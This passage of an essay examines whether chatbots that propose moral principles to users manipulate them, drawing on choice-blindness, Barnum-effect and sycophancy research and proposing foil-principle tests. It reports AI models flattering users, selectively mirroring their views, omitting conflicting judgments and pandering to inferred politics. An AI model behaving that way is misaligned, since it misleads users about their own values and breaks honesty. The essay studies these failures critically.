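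But the students did not know that anyone was trying to change their values. McLellan's team told them the study was about how values and attitudes relate to each other. The team hid the real reason for the last session by saying it had improved the questionnaires in response to the students' suggestions. Even the information sheet at the end did not mention that the researchers had expected values to change. A student who wondered whether the experimenter's remarks were fair therefore lacked an important reason to suspect them.

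The remarks also presented one interpretation of the data as fact. When McLellan let students interpret the same tables for themselves, their values did not change significantly. He thought this was because people avoid discovering uncomfortable things about themselves. But the students may just as well have found other interpretations more convincing. If so, the full procedure worked by giving students a conclusion that they did not have to draw from the tables.

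The charge of manipulation is based on Rokeach's hidden purpose and one-sided interpretation, not on whether equality deserved a higher rank. He could have shown students the tables without hiding his purpose or giving a one-sided interpretation.

### Socrates and the right to take things back

None of this makes it wrong to point out inconsistencies. Someone who believes contradictory things is mistaken about at least one of them, and would usually want to know. Socrates pointed out inconsistencies systematically. In Plato's *Republic*, he considers the suggestion that justice means telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. He then asks about a friend who lends someone weapons, goes mad and demands them back. Everyone agrees that it would be wrong to return them, so the definition fails.

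Socrates uses a judgment about a case to test a principle, while the chatbot uses a principle to overturn a judgment about a case. Reflective equilibrium allows both moves but requires neither. The classicist Gregory Vlastos pointed out that Socrates' arguments, too, prove only that a set of statements is inconsistent, although Socrates often concludes that a particular one is false.

Socratic questioning can also pressure people. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles complains that two earlier speakers contradicted themselves only because they were ashamed to say what they really thought. On the pressure account, this kind of shame can make an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version by Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, in which influence becomes manipulative when someone stops mainly trying to convince the other person in good faith and instead applies pressure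 to get their assent. The chatbot's remark about the doctor fits that description if its purpose is to get the person to agree to A and refusing would make the person look incoherent.

In the same dialogue, however, Socrates offers to take back any earlier point that Polus thinks they were wrong to agree on. This makes disagreeing less embarrassing, because Polus can take back one point without losing the whole argument.

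### Making each way out equally easy

The offer to Polus suggests that a system that proposes values should make revising a judgment as easy as accepting the principle. A system fails this test if the woman can accept A with one click but has to restart the interview to change what she said about the padded CV. Rokeach's procedure also does poorly, because the experimenter suggested only one way to resolve the supposed conflict.

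But the chatbot that tells her to change her mind about the doctor meets the criterion, because it is pushing her to revise that judgment. The criterion therefore has to require that dropping or rewriting the principle be as easy as accepting it, and that keeping a judgment be as easy as revising it. In the doctor case, the screen could show that A conflicts with her verdict and let her change either one, correct the description of the case, or leave the matter open.

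Giving her an equally easy way to change a verdict does not help if there is no real conflict. In the consistency version, the chatbot falsely claims that rejecting A would contradict her first six verdicts, so none of them needs to change. The system has to identify a conflict correctly before it asks her to choose how to resolve it.

The criterion would also be too strict for ordinary argument. In a 1972 article, Peter Singer starts from the judgment that a passer-by ought to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, and argues for a principle that would require people in rich countries to give away much of their money. He does not make it equally easy to conclude that the passer-by may let the child drown, and he has no duty to, because he is openly arguing for a view about what people ought to do. Favouring one answer is harder to excuse in a system that claims to report what a person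 already values.

Even if two buttons are the same size, users may be less willing to press one labeled "correct your mistake" than one labeled "confirm your value". Developers could measure this effect by randomly varying the wording and order of the options. If 40% of users changed their verdict on the doctor under one version and 10% under another, then the answers of at least 30% of users would depend on which version they saw.

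## Flattering people by repeating their views back to them

A chatbot can also influence the woman without picking a principle for her or telling her what consistency requires. Suppose she has judged seven cases, the six deceptions and the doctor who hid the prognosis, and then says she thinks her view is that deception is wrong unless it is a kindness to the person deceived. This is D, the principle that a system trained on acceptance learned to show people, but this time she came up with it herself. The chatbot replies that honesty is her rule, that kindness is the one thing she puts above it, and that she judged the friend's speech and the grandson's arrest that way.

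This is mirroring: stating a person's existing views back to them, usually in a better form. Everything in the reply is true, but it leaves out a good deal:

- Tensions: D conflicts with two of her verdicts. She allowed the lie to the burglar, which did him no kindness, and she condemned the doctor, who was trying to comfort his patient.
- Rivals: C (facts that someone has a claim to) fits all seven verdicts.
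- Costs: friends who know that she tells kind lies have less reason to believe her when she praises their work.

The reply hardly compliments her at all. It flatters her by making her view look better than it is.

True examples can also make her more certain than she should be. Suppose she doesn't remember all seven of her verdicts, and thinks it equally likely that D fits all of them or only five. The chatbot reminds her of five that fit. If it had picked those five at random, the chance that all of them would fit is 1 in 21 if D fits only five verdicts, so she should raise her confidence that D fits all seven from 50% to 21/22, or about 95%. But a chatbot that mentions only fitting examples would have found five either way, so she should stay at 50%.

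### When leaving something out misleads

Every reply leaves out almost everything that could be said, so omission can't be manipulative in itself. It misleads when the listener can reasonably take silence to mean there was nothing to mention, which depends on the speaker's role. If the woman hires a speechwriter to put D into fine words for a wedding toast, she won't conclude that D has no problems. But if a surveyor she hires to inspect a house praises the windows and doesn't mention the damp, she will conclude that the house is dry.

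A chatbot that offers to help people find out what they value is more like the surveyor. It invites the woman to rely on it to tell her what her judgments have in common, so she can expect it to mention judgments that don't fit. The duty is strongest for these tensions, because they are part of what she asked about. It also covers rivals the system has found. It is weaker for costs, because people might count endlessly many things as costs of a moral view, and she didn't ask whether D was a good principle to live by.

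A company could try to avoid the duty with a notice that its product only rephrases what users say. The notice would help if users took it in, but they may still hear approval where nobody has expressed any. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study of AI systems' tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" A model that offers suggestions without questioning X can seem to accept it.

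### Three accounts of the same reply

On the covert account, the answer depends on how easily the woman could notice what is missing. The missing verdicts are her own, unlike B and C in the silent version, so she may only have to scroll up to find them. C is harder to notice because she would have to think of it herself. The mirroring is therefore partly covert, and it would be less covert if the chatbot kept a list of her verdicts next to its reply.

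On the trickery account, whether a reply is manipulative depends on what the speaker is trying to do, so suppose again that a human interviewer writes it. If he leaves out the doctor so that she will think D covers everything, he is trying to give her a false belief, and he manipulates her without saying anything false. If he thinks her verdict on the doctor was a slip and hides it so that it won't mislead her, this is close to Breakey's rational manipulation. If he only wants her to enjoy the conversation, he isn't trying to mislead her, so on this account he doesn't manipulate her, even if she ends up with the same false belief.

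Klenk's carelessness account covers the interviewer who only wants to please her, because he would have written the same reply whether or not it showed her any reasons for holding D. It also covers software that has learned to mirror people because they reward it.

An auditor could test for this kind of carelessness with two invented users who both state D. One user's verdicts all fit D, and the other's conflict with it. If both get the same warm summary, the system is ignoring verdicts that should affect the summary.

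### In defence of repeating people's views

Accurately repeating people's views back to them can be a way of respecting them. The psychotherapist Carl Rogers tried to restore his clients' ability to sense their own values and act on them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) cite him in *Who's in Charge?* to support their view that each person has to discover their own values. They think an AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgments with its own, even if the intentions behind it are good.

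Unsolicited criticism can also be intrusive. Someone who explains why she lied to a grieving friend may want to be understood, and she hasn't asked anyone to test her principles. Criticism also steers people. If the chatbot mentions only the doctor, it pushes her towards allowing fewer kind lies, and if it mentions only the burglar, it pushes her towards allowing lies that aren't kind at all. A chatbot that raised the same objection with millions of users might change more minds than one that raised none.

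This is a good defence of complete mirroring, but it doesn't extend to selective mirroring. Her verdict on the doctor is as much her own view as D is, so a chatbot can mention both and still only repeat what she thinks. If it leaves out the verdict, it has edited her views. The charge of imposition is more plausible for costs she has never considered, because the chatbot would have to introduce them itself. It could ask whether she wants to hear objections.

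### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their imagined behaviour. In the third experiment, people chatted for eight turns about a real conflict of their own, with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. All participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the ratings of people who got flattering replies differed from those of the others, in points on a seven-point scale.

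| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves rather than flattering ones making them surer. The flattering replies also endorsed people's actions, which goes further than restating a principle, so a chatbot that only mirrored people's values might have a smaller effect.

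In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. They suggest that this may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

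Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and people who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected. Their judgments did not differ significantly with the warmth of the tone or with whether they believed a human had written the reply. An "AI-generated" label is therefore unlikely to protect the woman, because she would learn from it who wrote the summary but not what is missing from it.

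Political opinions show a similar pattern. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press, participants first rated how strongly they supported a policy, such as gun control, and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a condition. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Flattered participants also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

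Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of flattery that usually occur together. The one-sided choice of facts changed how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation affected how much people enjoyed the exchange. If this carries over to values, a developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided facts would get a less pleasant chatbot with much the same influence. A warm tone made no difference in the experiments on personal conflicts, which is consistent with this.

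Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which strengthens the charge of covert influence. The woman could scroll up and look for verdicts the chatbot left out, but she is unlikely to if its agreement makes it seem impartial.

People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, even when it agrees only by chance. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with an assistant built on a GPT-5 model. The researchers assigned each assistant's opinion at random. Participants found the assistant more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no such effect. So users who call a value-elicitation system perceptive may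 partly mean that it agrees with them.

### What deployed systems do

Commercial models flatter people even when no experimenter tells them to. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 forum posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. That test covered models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared.

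Systems can also mirror views that users haven't stated outright. *AI Pandering* describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which other language models played users with different political leanings, without ever naming their ideology. It found that in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view 60 to 90% of the time. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. That is worse than omission, because when two users are given different levels of confidence in the same fact, at least one of them has been told something inaccurate. But the users were simulated, so the audit can't show how real people respond.

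Training a model to express good values may not solve the problem. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained models on 15 values, including honesty and open-mindedness, and found that every one made the models more validating and sycophantic.

*Values in the Wild*, a study by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, measured mirroring in 308,210 real conversations from one week of February 2025, all of which called for subjective answers. The researchers used Claude models to list the values that users stated and the values that Claude's replies expressed, and counted it as mirroring when the same value appeared in both.

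| Claude's response to the user's values | Share with mirroring |
|---|---|
| Strong or mild support | 20.1% |
| Reframing | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 1.2% |

As expected, mirroring is most common in supportive replies, since supporting a value often involves expressing it. The figure for reframing suggests that Claude sometimes affirms a user's value while adding another perspective, which is roughly what the woman would need.

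The rates also varied by value. When users expressed professionalism, Claude did too in 69.1% of conversations, and for self-compassion the rate was 68.2%. Writing a cover letter in a professional tone because the user asked for one isn't flattery. Telling a person who values self-compassion to be kind to themselves might be good advice, or it might help them avoid an apology they owe. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the mirroring they found was appropriate or sycophantic. Matching value labels aren't enough to tell, because they don't record what the reply left out.

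### People who ask for a verdict

*Who's in Charge?* looks for a different problem, in which people hand their moral judgment over to the system. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. One of their categories is value judgment distortion potential, which they define as users delegating moral judgments and their understanding of their values to AI. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation that passed a first screening:

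| Level | What it looks like | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The AI becomes the judge of right and wrong, as in "tell me if I'm a good person" | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

At that rate, 100 million conversations a day on a service would include about 48,000 severe cases. In moderate and severe cases, users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic", and users rarely objected.

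These rates don't measure mirroring. The woman who states D hasn't asked for a verdict, so her conversation might not count even as mild. Some mirroring probably falls under a separate category, reality distortion potential, where the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of users' existing beliefs. Severe cases in that category occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they actively ask for these answers and usually accept them. This fairly describes someone who wants the AI to decide for her, but a person can ask for an answer and still be manipulated by it. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" may want an honest opinion and instead get an answer chosen to please her.

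In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour, although one test suggests that the link is weaker than it looks. Sharma and colleagues had a preference model, which scores answers during training, choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing by its scores did not make such replies much more or less common.

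### What transcripts cannot show

Sharma and colleagues call distortion potential "actualized" when a conversation contains signs that the distortion occurred. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of the main sample and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. They warn that this does not show that value judgments were never distorted. Their method detects such distortion only if users say in the same conversation that they recognise the harm, for instance by expressing regret. People whom a chatbot has flattered into greater certainty don't yet recognise any harm, so the count would be zero even if this happened often.

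The ratings have the same weakness. Rated conversations with signs of actualized value judgment distortion got a smaller share of thumbs-up than average. But those signs often included regret, so these users were unlikely to be satisfied. Their low ratings are weak evidence about users who never noticed the distortion.

Transcripts also don't show what a person valued before the conversation. Huang and colleagues recorded whether the user and the AI both expressed a value, but not who expressed it first. Even knowing the order would not show where the value came from, because a user may state a value she picked up from the same chatbot a week earlier, and both studies analysed each conversation separately.

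Omissions are the hardest to find. A log of the woman's conversation would show her stating D and the chatbot agreeing, with two accurate examples. If she had given her verdicts on the burglar and the doctor in another conversation, an auditor couldn't tell from the log that the chatbot had left out verdicts that conflict with D. The auditor would need her earlier verdicts and would have to know whether the chatbot had access to them when it replied.

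## Whether people reject principles that do not fit their judgments

An auditor may not be able to tell from a log what a chatbot left out, but the woman knows her own verdicts. Developers may therefore ask her to approve each proposed principle, hoping she will refuse any that don't fit her verdicts. Her approval is evidence that a principle fits only if she would refuse one that didn't.

### Accepting the opposite of one's own answer

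Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one has been given something one did not choose, or that an answer attributed to one is not the answer one gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test for it in moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, for instance that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The others rated statements about issues then in the news, such as government surveillance of e-mail.

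The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded the page over the back of the board, the slip stuck there and exposed the reversed statements, but the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should not monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. They also repeated each answer back as a question so that nobody would misunderstand the rating.

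Participants corrected 47.2% of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once.

| Statements | Noticed at once | Reported only afterwards | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

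The total number of reversals people missed did not differ significantly between principles and issues, although Hall and colleagues had expected people to miss more reversed principles because abstract statements leave more room for exceptions. People did notice more of the reversed issues immediately, because politically active participants were quick to spot them. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions in general corrected no more reversals than the rest. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given the statement an extreme rating, but about a third of reversals went uncorrected even when the rating was 1 or 9.

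Hall and colleagues suggest that some flexibility may be reasonable on questions as complicated as the ones they asked. They don't conclude that these people had no real moral views.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a much lower detection rate in an experiment that copied how companies collect human feedback to train chatbots. Fifty people repeatedly chose the better of two AI-written answers and gave their reasons on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a text that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other text, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

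Participants were judging unfamiliar texts rather than values. They had little reason to remember which answer they had picked and could no longer see the two side by side, so the 91% can't be carried over to moral principles. Wu also found that about 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people described the trick in a final questionnaire, although they had not objected to any swap as it happened. Someone who clicks "yes, that's me" may likewise have doubts and keep them to herself, and a system that counts approvals would miss them.

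It is hard to say whether people would accept a wrongly inferred principle more or less readily than a reversed answer. Hall's participants had rated the original statement minutes earlier, so they only had to remember it. The woman has never seen A (more harm than good) before and has to go back through her six cases to check it, which should make errors harder to catch. But Hall's participants were looking at what seemed to be the form they had filled in by hand, which is harder to doubt than a chatbot's guess.

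### Descriptions that fit almost everybody

People can also accept a description because it would suit nearly anyone. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them what looked like an individual assessment. All 39 had received the same text, which he had taken mostly from an astrology book. It told them, for example, that they wanted other people to like them and tended to be critical of themselves. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average. Psychologists now call this tendency the Barnum effect.

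The students were partly right, since most people do want others to like them, but they wrongly thought that the test had discovered something about them in particular. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman, "You value honesty, but you know that kindness sometimes matters more." This is true of her and would be true of most other users. She may be impressed by how well the chatbot describes her, even though it could have written the sentence without access to any of her judgments.

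*Divination by Prompt* (2026) uses the Barnum effect to explain why people on Chinese social media call the chatbot DeepSeek's fortune-telling accurate, sometimes "scarily" accurate. Users fit its adaptable text to their own situation by supplying the details themselves. They are also more likely to post about a striking success than about a dull or mistaken prediction, so the posts make the chatbot look better than it is. Testimonials for a product that infers people's values would have the same bias.

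Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people believed made-up predictions about their own behaviour. The 238 participants answered questions about their date of birth and personality, then played an investment game with $10,000 in virtual money. They then read three predictions of how they would invest in future, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality and one on an AI's analysis of their behaviour. Lee had written all the predictions in advance. They told a randomly chosen half of the participants that they were rational investors who could expect above-average returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

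People who got the flattering version rated the predictions significantly more valid, personal, reliable and useful. Those who believed the astrological and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI's. A more analytical thinking style made no significant difference, so it may not protect people much.

The experiment didn't compare the invented predictions with accurate ones, so it can't show whether people would have preferred a true prediction. The flattering version may also have been correct for more of the participants. But the two groups differed only by chance, and neither prediction was based on what participants did in the game, so the flattering version probably seemed more personal because it was kinder.

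### What people caught and missed after a month of chatting

A system that has detailed information about a person can offer more than general flattery, and its mistakes may be easier to see. Yun and colleagues gave people an unusually good chance to find such mistakes. After the month of chats with "Day", a language model filled in a 57-item values questionnaire for each of the 20 participants, who had already answered it themselves. The participants could then compare the two sets of scores, which ran from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and read the model's reason for each of its scores.

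The model gave exactly the participant's answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time, so more than a third of its scores were off by two points or more. Here are five of those:

| Value | Own score | Model's score | The model's grounds | The participant's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | He had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch | Found the connection forced |
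| Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | She had called herself embarrassed to exist | Said she doesn't much care what others think |
| Power over people | 2 | 5 | He liked to "psychoanalyse" the bot and provoke reactions | Said he was only curious |
| Caring for nature | 6 | 2 | It did not connect his meditation with nature | Was surprised that it missed the link |
| A secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | The subject had never come up | Decided that the model was right |

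In the last case, the model inferred from the man's silence about national security that he didn't care about it, although few people discuss that subject with a friendly chatbot. He read the explanation and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. He may also have been right to reconsider, since a 5 on a questionnaire can be a careless answer. Either way, the model had given him no evidence about his values.

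Thirteen participants still left convinced that AI can understand human values, but that is a belief about AI in general, and a person can hold it after finding several errors in their own profile. Participants found the errors in the table under favourable conditions, though. They could see the model's reasons and compare its answers with their own earlier ones, and the interviewer wanted to hear objections. A user who sees only a finished principle and a button has none of these advantages.

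### A test with foil principles

A more direct way to find out whether people reject what doesn't fit is to show them principles that researchers know to be wrong for them. Such a principle is a foil. The researchers would first collect case judgments and then show each person one of three kinds of principle, always under the label "This is the principle behind your judgments." For the woman's six verdicts on deception, these could be:

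| Proposed principle | Where it comes from | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deception is wrong when it withholds facts that someone has a claim to for a decision of their own | Her own judgments | 6 of 6 |
| Deception is wrong when the other person trusts you | A stranger's judgments | 4 of 6 |
| Deception is always wrong, however kindly meant | Written to contradict her | 3 of 6 |

The stranger's principle fails in the cases of the dull speech and the grandmother, where the friend and the grandmother both trust the person deceiving them. It is a good foil because it sounds like something a decent person would say. If the foils were clumsy and the fitting principles elegant, people might reject the foils for their style, so the researchers should match the two kinds of principle for length and warmth.

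Researchers also need to check every foil against the judgments of the person who will see it. A stranger's principle may happen to fit her judgments, in which case accepting it would not be a mistake.

One person can see all three kinds if each is about a different topic, such as deception, promises and loyalty. If the person saw three different sentences about deception, each labelled as the principle behind the same judgments, they would realize it was a trick.

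Some participants should see the same foils with an accurate label, such as "Another participant's principle". If 65% accept a foil when it is labeled as coming from their own judgments, and 40% accept it when it is labeled as coming from someone else's, the false label accounts for 25 percentage points.

### What a yes is worth

Suppose the test shows that people endorse 80% of the principles that fit their judgments and 65% of the foils. Now take 200 proposals, half of which fit. People endorse 80 of the fitting principles and 65 of the others, 145 in all. The chance that an endorsed principle fits is therefore

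80 / (80 + 65) ≈ 55%

Users' endorsement raised the probability that a principle fit their judgments only from 50% to 55%, although they endorsed four out of five of the principles that did fit. That endorsement rate would look like a success in a product report.

Developers learn more from a refusal. People refuse 20 fitting principles and 35 foils, so the chance that a refused principle fits is 20 in 55, or about 36%. In the next table, people still endorse 80% of fitting principles, and only the rate at which they endorse foils changes.

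| Foils endorsed | Chance that an endorsed principle fits | Chance that a refused principle fits |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | 36% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 5% | 94% | 17% |

A developer could object that a good system's proposals fit much more than half the time. If 90% of them fit, then about 92% of the ones users endorse do. But the users' approval adds only about two percentage points. The rest comes from the system's accuracy, which the developer has to establish in some other way.

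The same calculation shows roughly how strongly acceptance indicated that an answer was the participant's own in the choice blindness experiments. Participants in the park left 52.8% of the reversals uncorrected. Even if they accepted all their real answers, acceptance would raise the chance that an answer was theirs from 50% to 65%. If they left 91% of the reversals uncorrected, as in Wu's results, the chance would rise to 52%.

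Nobody can do this calculation for the published endorsement rates for proposed values, because those rates come without a foil rate. One example is the 89.1% of participants in Moral Graph Elicitation who felt well represented.

### Good reasons to accept a foil

Not everyone who accepts a foil has made a mistake, because sometimes the foil is too vague to conflict with their judgments. "Be honest unless you have a good reason not to" doesn't contradict any of the woman's verdicts, wherever the researchers got it from. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that most people agree with abstract principles such as "respect autonomy", possibly without ever having thought about them. It cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who made this point about survey answers in 1964.

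A result from Bell and colleagues also suggests that people struggle to tell principles apart one at a time. They compared principles derived from people's choices alone with principles derived from both choices and written reasons. When participants rated the principles individually, the two sets did not differ significantly in how much people preferred them, or on six of seven other measures. This suggests that a foil test needs sentences with definite consequences, though it doesn't show that anyone accepted a bad principle, because neither set consisted of foils.

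*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes two checks that would help here. Researchers can word the same principle in two ways, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", and see whether people endorse both. They can also force a trade-off in a concrete case to see whether agreeing with an abstract principle predicts what people decide. In the woman's case, they could ask her whether she would still praise the dull speech if her friend trusted her to be frank.

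People may also accept a foil because they think it is a good principle. Someone may read "Deception is wrong when the other person trusts you" and decide to live by it, whatever she said about the speech. The researchers can identify such cases by asking both "Does this describe the judgments you gave?" and "Do you think it is right?" A person who answers no to the first and yes to the second understands that the principle doesn't describe her judgments but endorses it anyway. A product with a single "Accept" button can't distinguish her from someone who wrongly believes that it does describe them.

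People may also change their minds about the cases. In the study by Yun and colleagues, one woman gave caring for nature a 5, while the model gave her a 2. On reflection, she thought the 2 was fair because she did little about it. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, with AI-written profiles of how 20 people communicated at work. Each score came with excerpts from the person's own messages and meetings. The excerpts helped participants spot mistakes in the profile, but also led some to revise what they had said about themselves. The model tended to give people too much credit for socially desirable traits, so some of its errors would have been pleasant to accept.

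The researchers could detect changes of mind by asking people to judge the original cases again. If the woman endorses "Deception is always wrong" and now condemns the white lie about the speech, she has changed her verdict to fit the principle. If she endorses it but still thinks the lie was fine, she has accepted a principle that doesn't fit her judgment. A control group should judge the cases twice without seeing any principle, because some verdicts change even without one.

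A second round of verdicts can't show whether the change was a good one, though. She may have thought hard about the speech, or she may have given up her verdict on it to be consistent with a principle she was told was hers. Comparing the false label with the honest one helps to separate these cases. If people revise their verdicts equally often under both labels, the principle itself probably persuaded them.

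People who reject every foil have shown only that they notice when a principle conflicts with their judgments. A, B (the deceiver's own gain) and C (facts that someone has a claim to) all fit the woman's six verdicts, so she could pass the test and still accept whichever of them the system happened to choose. Some people may also refuse A, although it fits, because they hold C. A failed test is more informative than a passed one because it shows that endorsement is poor evidence even of fit, which is the easiest thing for a person to check.

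### How close researchers have come

No published study seems to have run this test on moral principles, but several have tried parts of it. In the largest, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), 450 people made 20 choices each in moral dilemmas and another 449 chose between films. In one condition, the researchers fitted two statistical models to each person's choices. One used ten meaningful dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition, and the other used ten random directions in the data. Participants then rated each model's prediction of what they would choose in a further case.

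They rated the meaningful model's predictions clearly higher, and the model was more accurate, by 8.1 percentage points on the dilemmas and 6.8 on the films. So people can tell better predictions of their choices from worse ones. But this is easier than judging a principle, because they only have to decide which of two options they prefer.

In another condition, the system described what each choice suggested about the person, who could keep or remove each description. For films, participants preferred profiles that used these corrections, although the corrections did not make the model's predictions more accurate. They may have liked the profiles better because they had helped write them. A system that lets users edit its proposals could likewise get higher approval without describing those users more accurately.

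Yun and colleagues came closer to using foils. Participants rated four AI-written answers to each of five questions without knowing how the system had produced them. One answer imitated the participant on the basis of the chats, and another used only their questionnaire scores. A third expressed random values, and the last was meant to express the opposite of the participant's views. These are the average ratings on the scale from 1 to 6:

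| Basis of the answer | Wealth and its duties | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

This is the best evidence that people reject what doesn't fit them. Participants were clearest about questions they had written themselves, such as what love means to them. The random answers, which are most like a stranger's principle, did better than the opposite ones, and some participants said the random answers sounded nice or could suit almost any values. One man gave both the imitation of him and its opposite a 6 because he agreed with different parts of each.

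The ratings covered both what an answer said and how it sounded, so people may have recognised some of the opposite answers by their tone. More importantly, nobody told participants that all four answers represented them. People who can recognise that a view isn't theirs in a blind comparison may still accept it when a system presents it as their own.

Children had more trouble in *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), where 23 learners of middle-school age chose between a profile of themselves as learners and its opposite. Fourteen chose correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing, but with so few participants, 17 correct choices were needed for significance. The profiles also described how the children liked to learn, not what they valued.

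A proper foil test would have to be larger, with about 140 people for each kind of principle, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 65% endorsement. Researchers would also have to tell participants afterwards which principles were foils, because false feedback can keep affecting people's views after the experiment ends. A company with a value-elicitation product already has most of what the test needs, since it can use other users' principles as the strangers' principles. It could then publish its foil rate next to its endorsement rate.

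## Proposals that become true because they are accepted

A foil test assumes that a principle either fits a person or doesn't before anyone proposes it. But someone who accepts a foil may start to live by it. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman that A (more harm than good) is her principle when it isn't. She believes the chatbot and uses A for a week to decide what to tell people. By the end of the week, A describes her quite well.

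### Reporting a value, sharpening it or installing it

The sentence "This is your principle" can report a value that she already holds, make a vague one definite, or install one that she didn't have. Her six verdicts on deception can't show which of these happened, because A fits them in any case. Her view of the doctor who hid a grim prognosis can, because A allows what he did and C (facts that someone has a claim to) does not. Suppose someone asks her about him before the chatbot proposes A, and again afterwards:

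| What the sentence does | Her view of the doctor before | Her view after accepting A |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a value | All right | All right |
| Makes a value definite | Can't decide | All right |
| Installs a value | Wrong | All right |

Making a value definite sounds harmless, but C would have made hers definite in the opposite direction.

Part of the proposal can't come true later. "This is the principle behind your judgments" is also a claim about how she reached her six verdicts, and nothing she does afterwards can change how she reached them. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority who had at first denied this came to believe it. Their belief couldn't make the illness real, though believing "You don't like egg salad" might have made that claim true.

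### A problem for the trickery account

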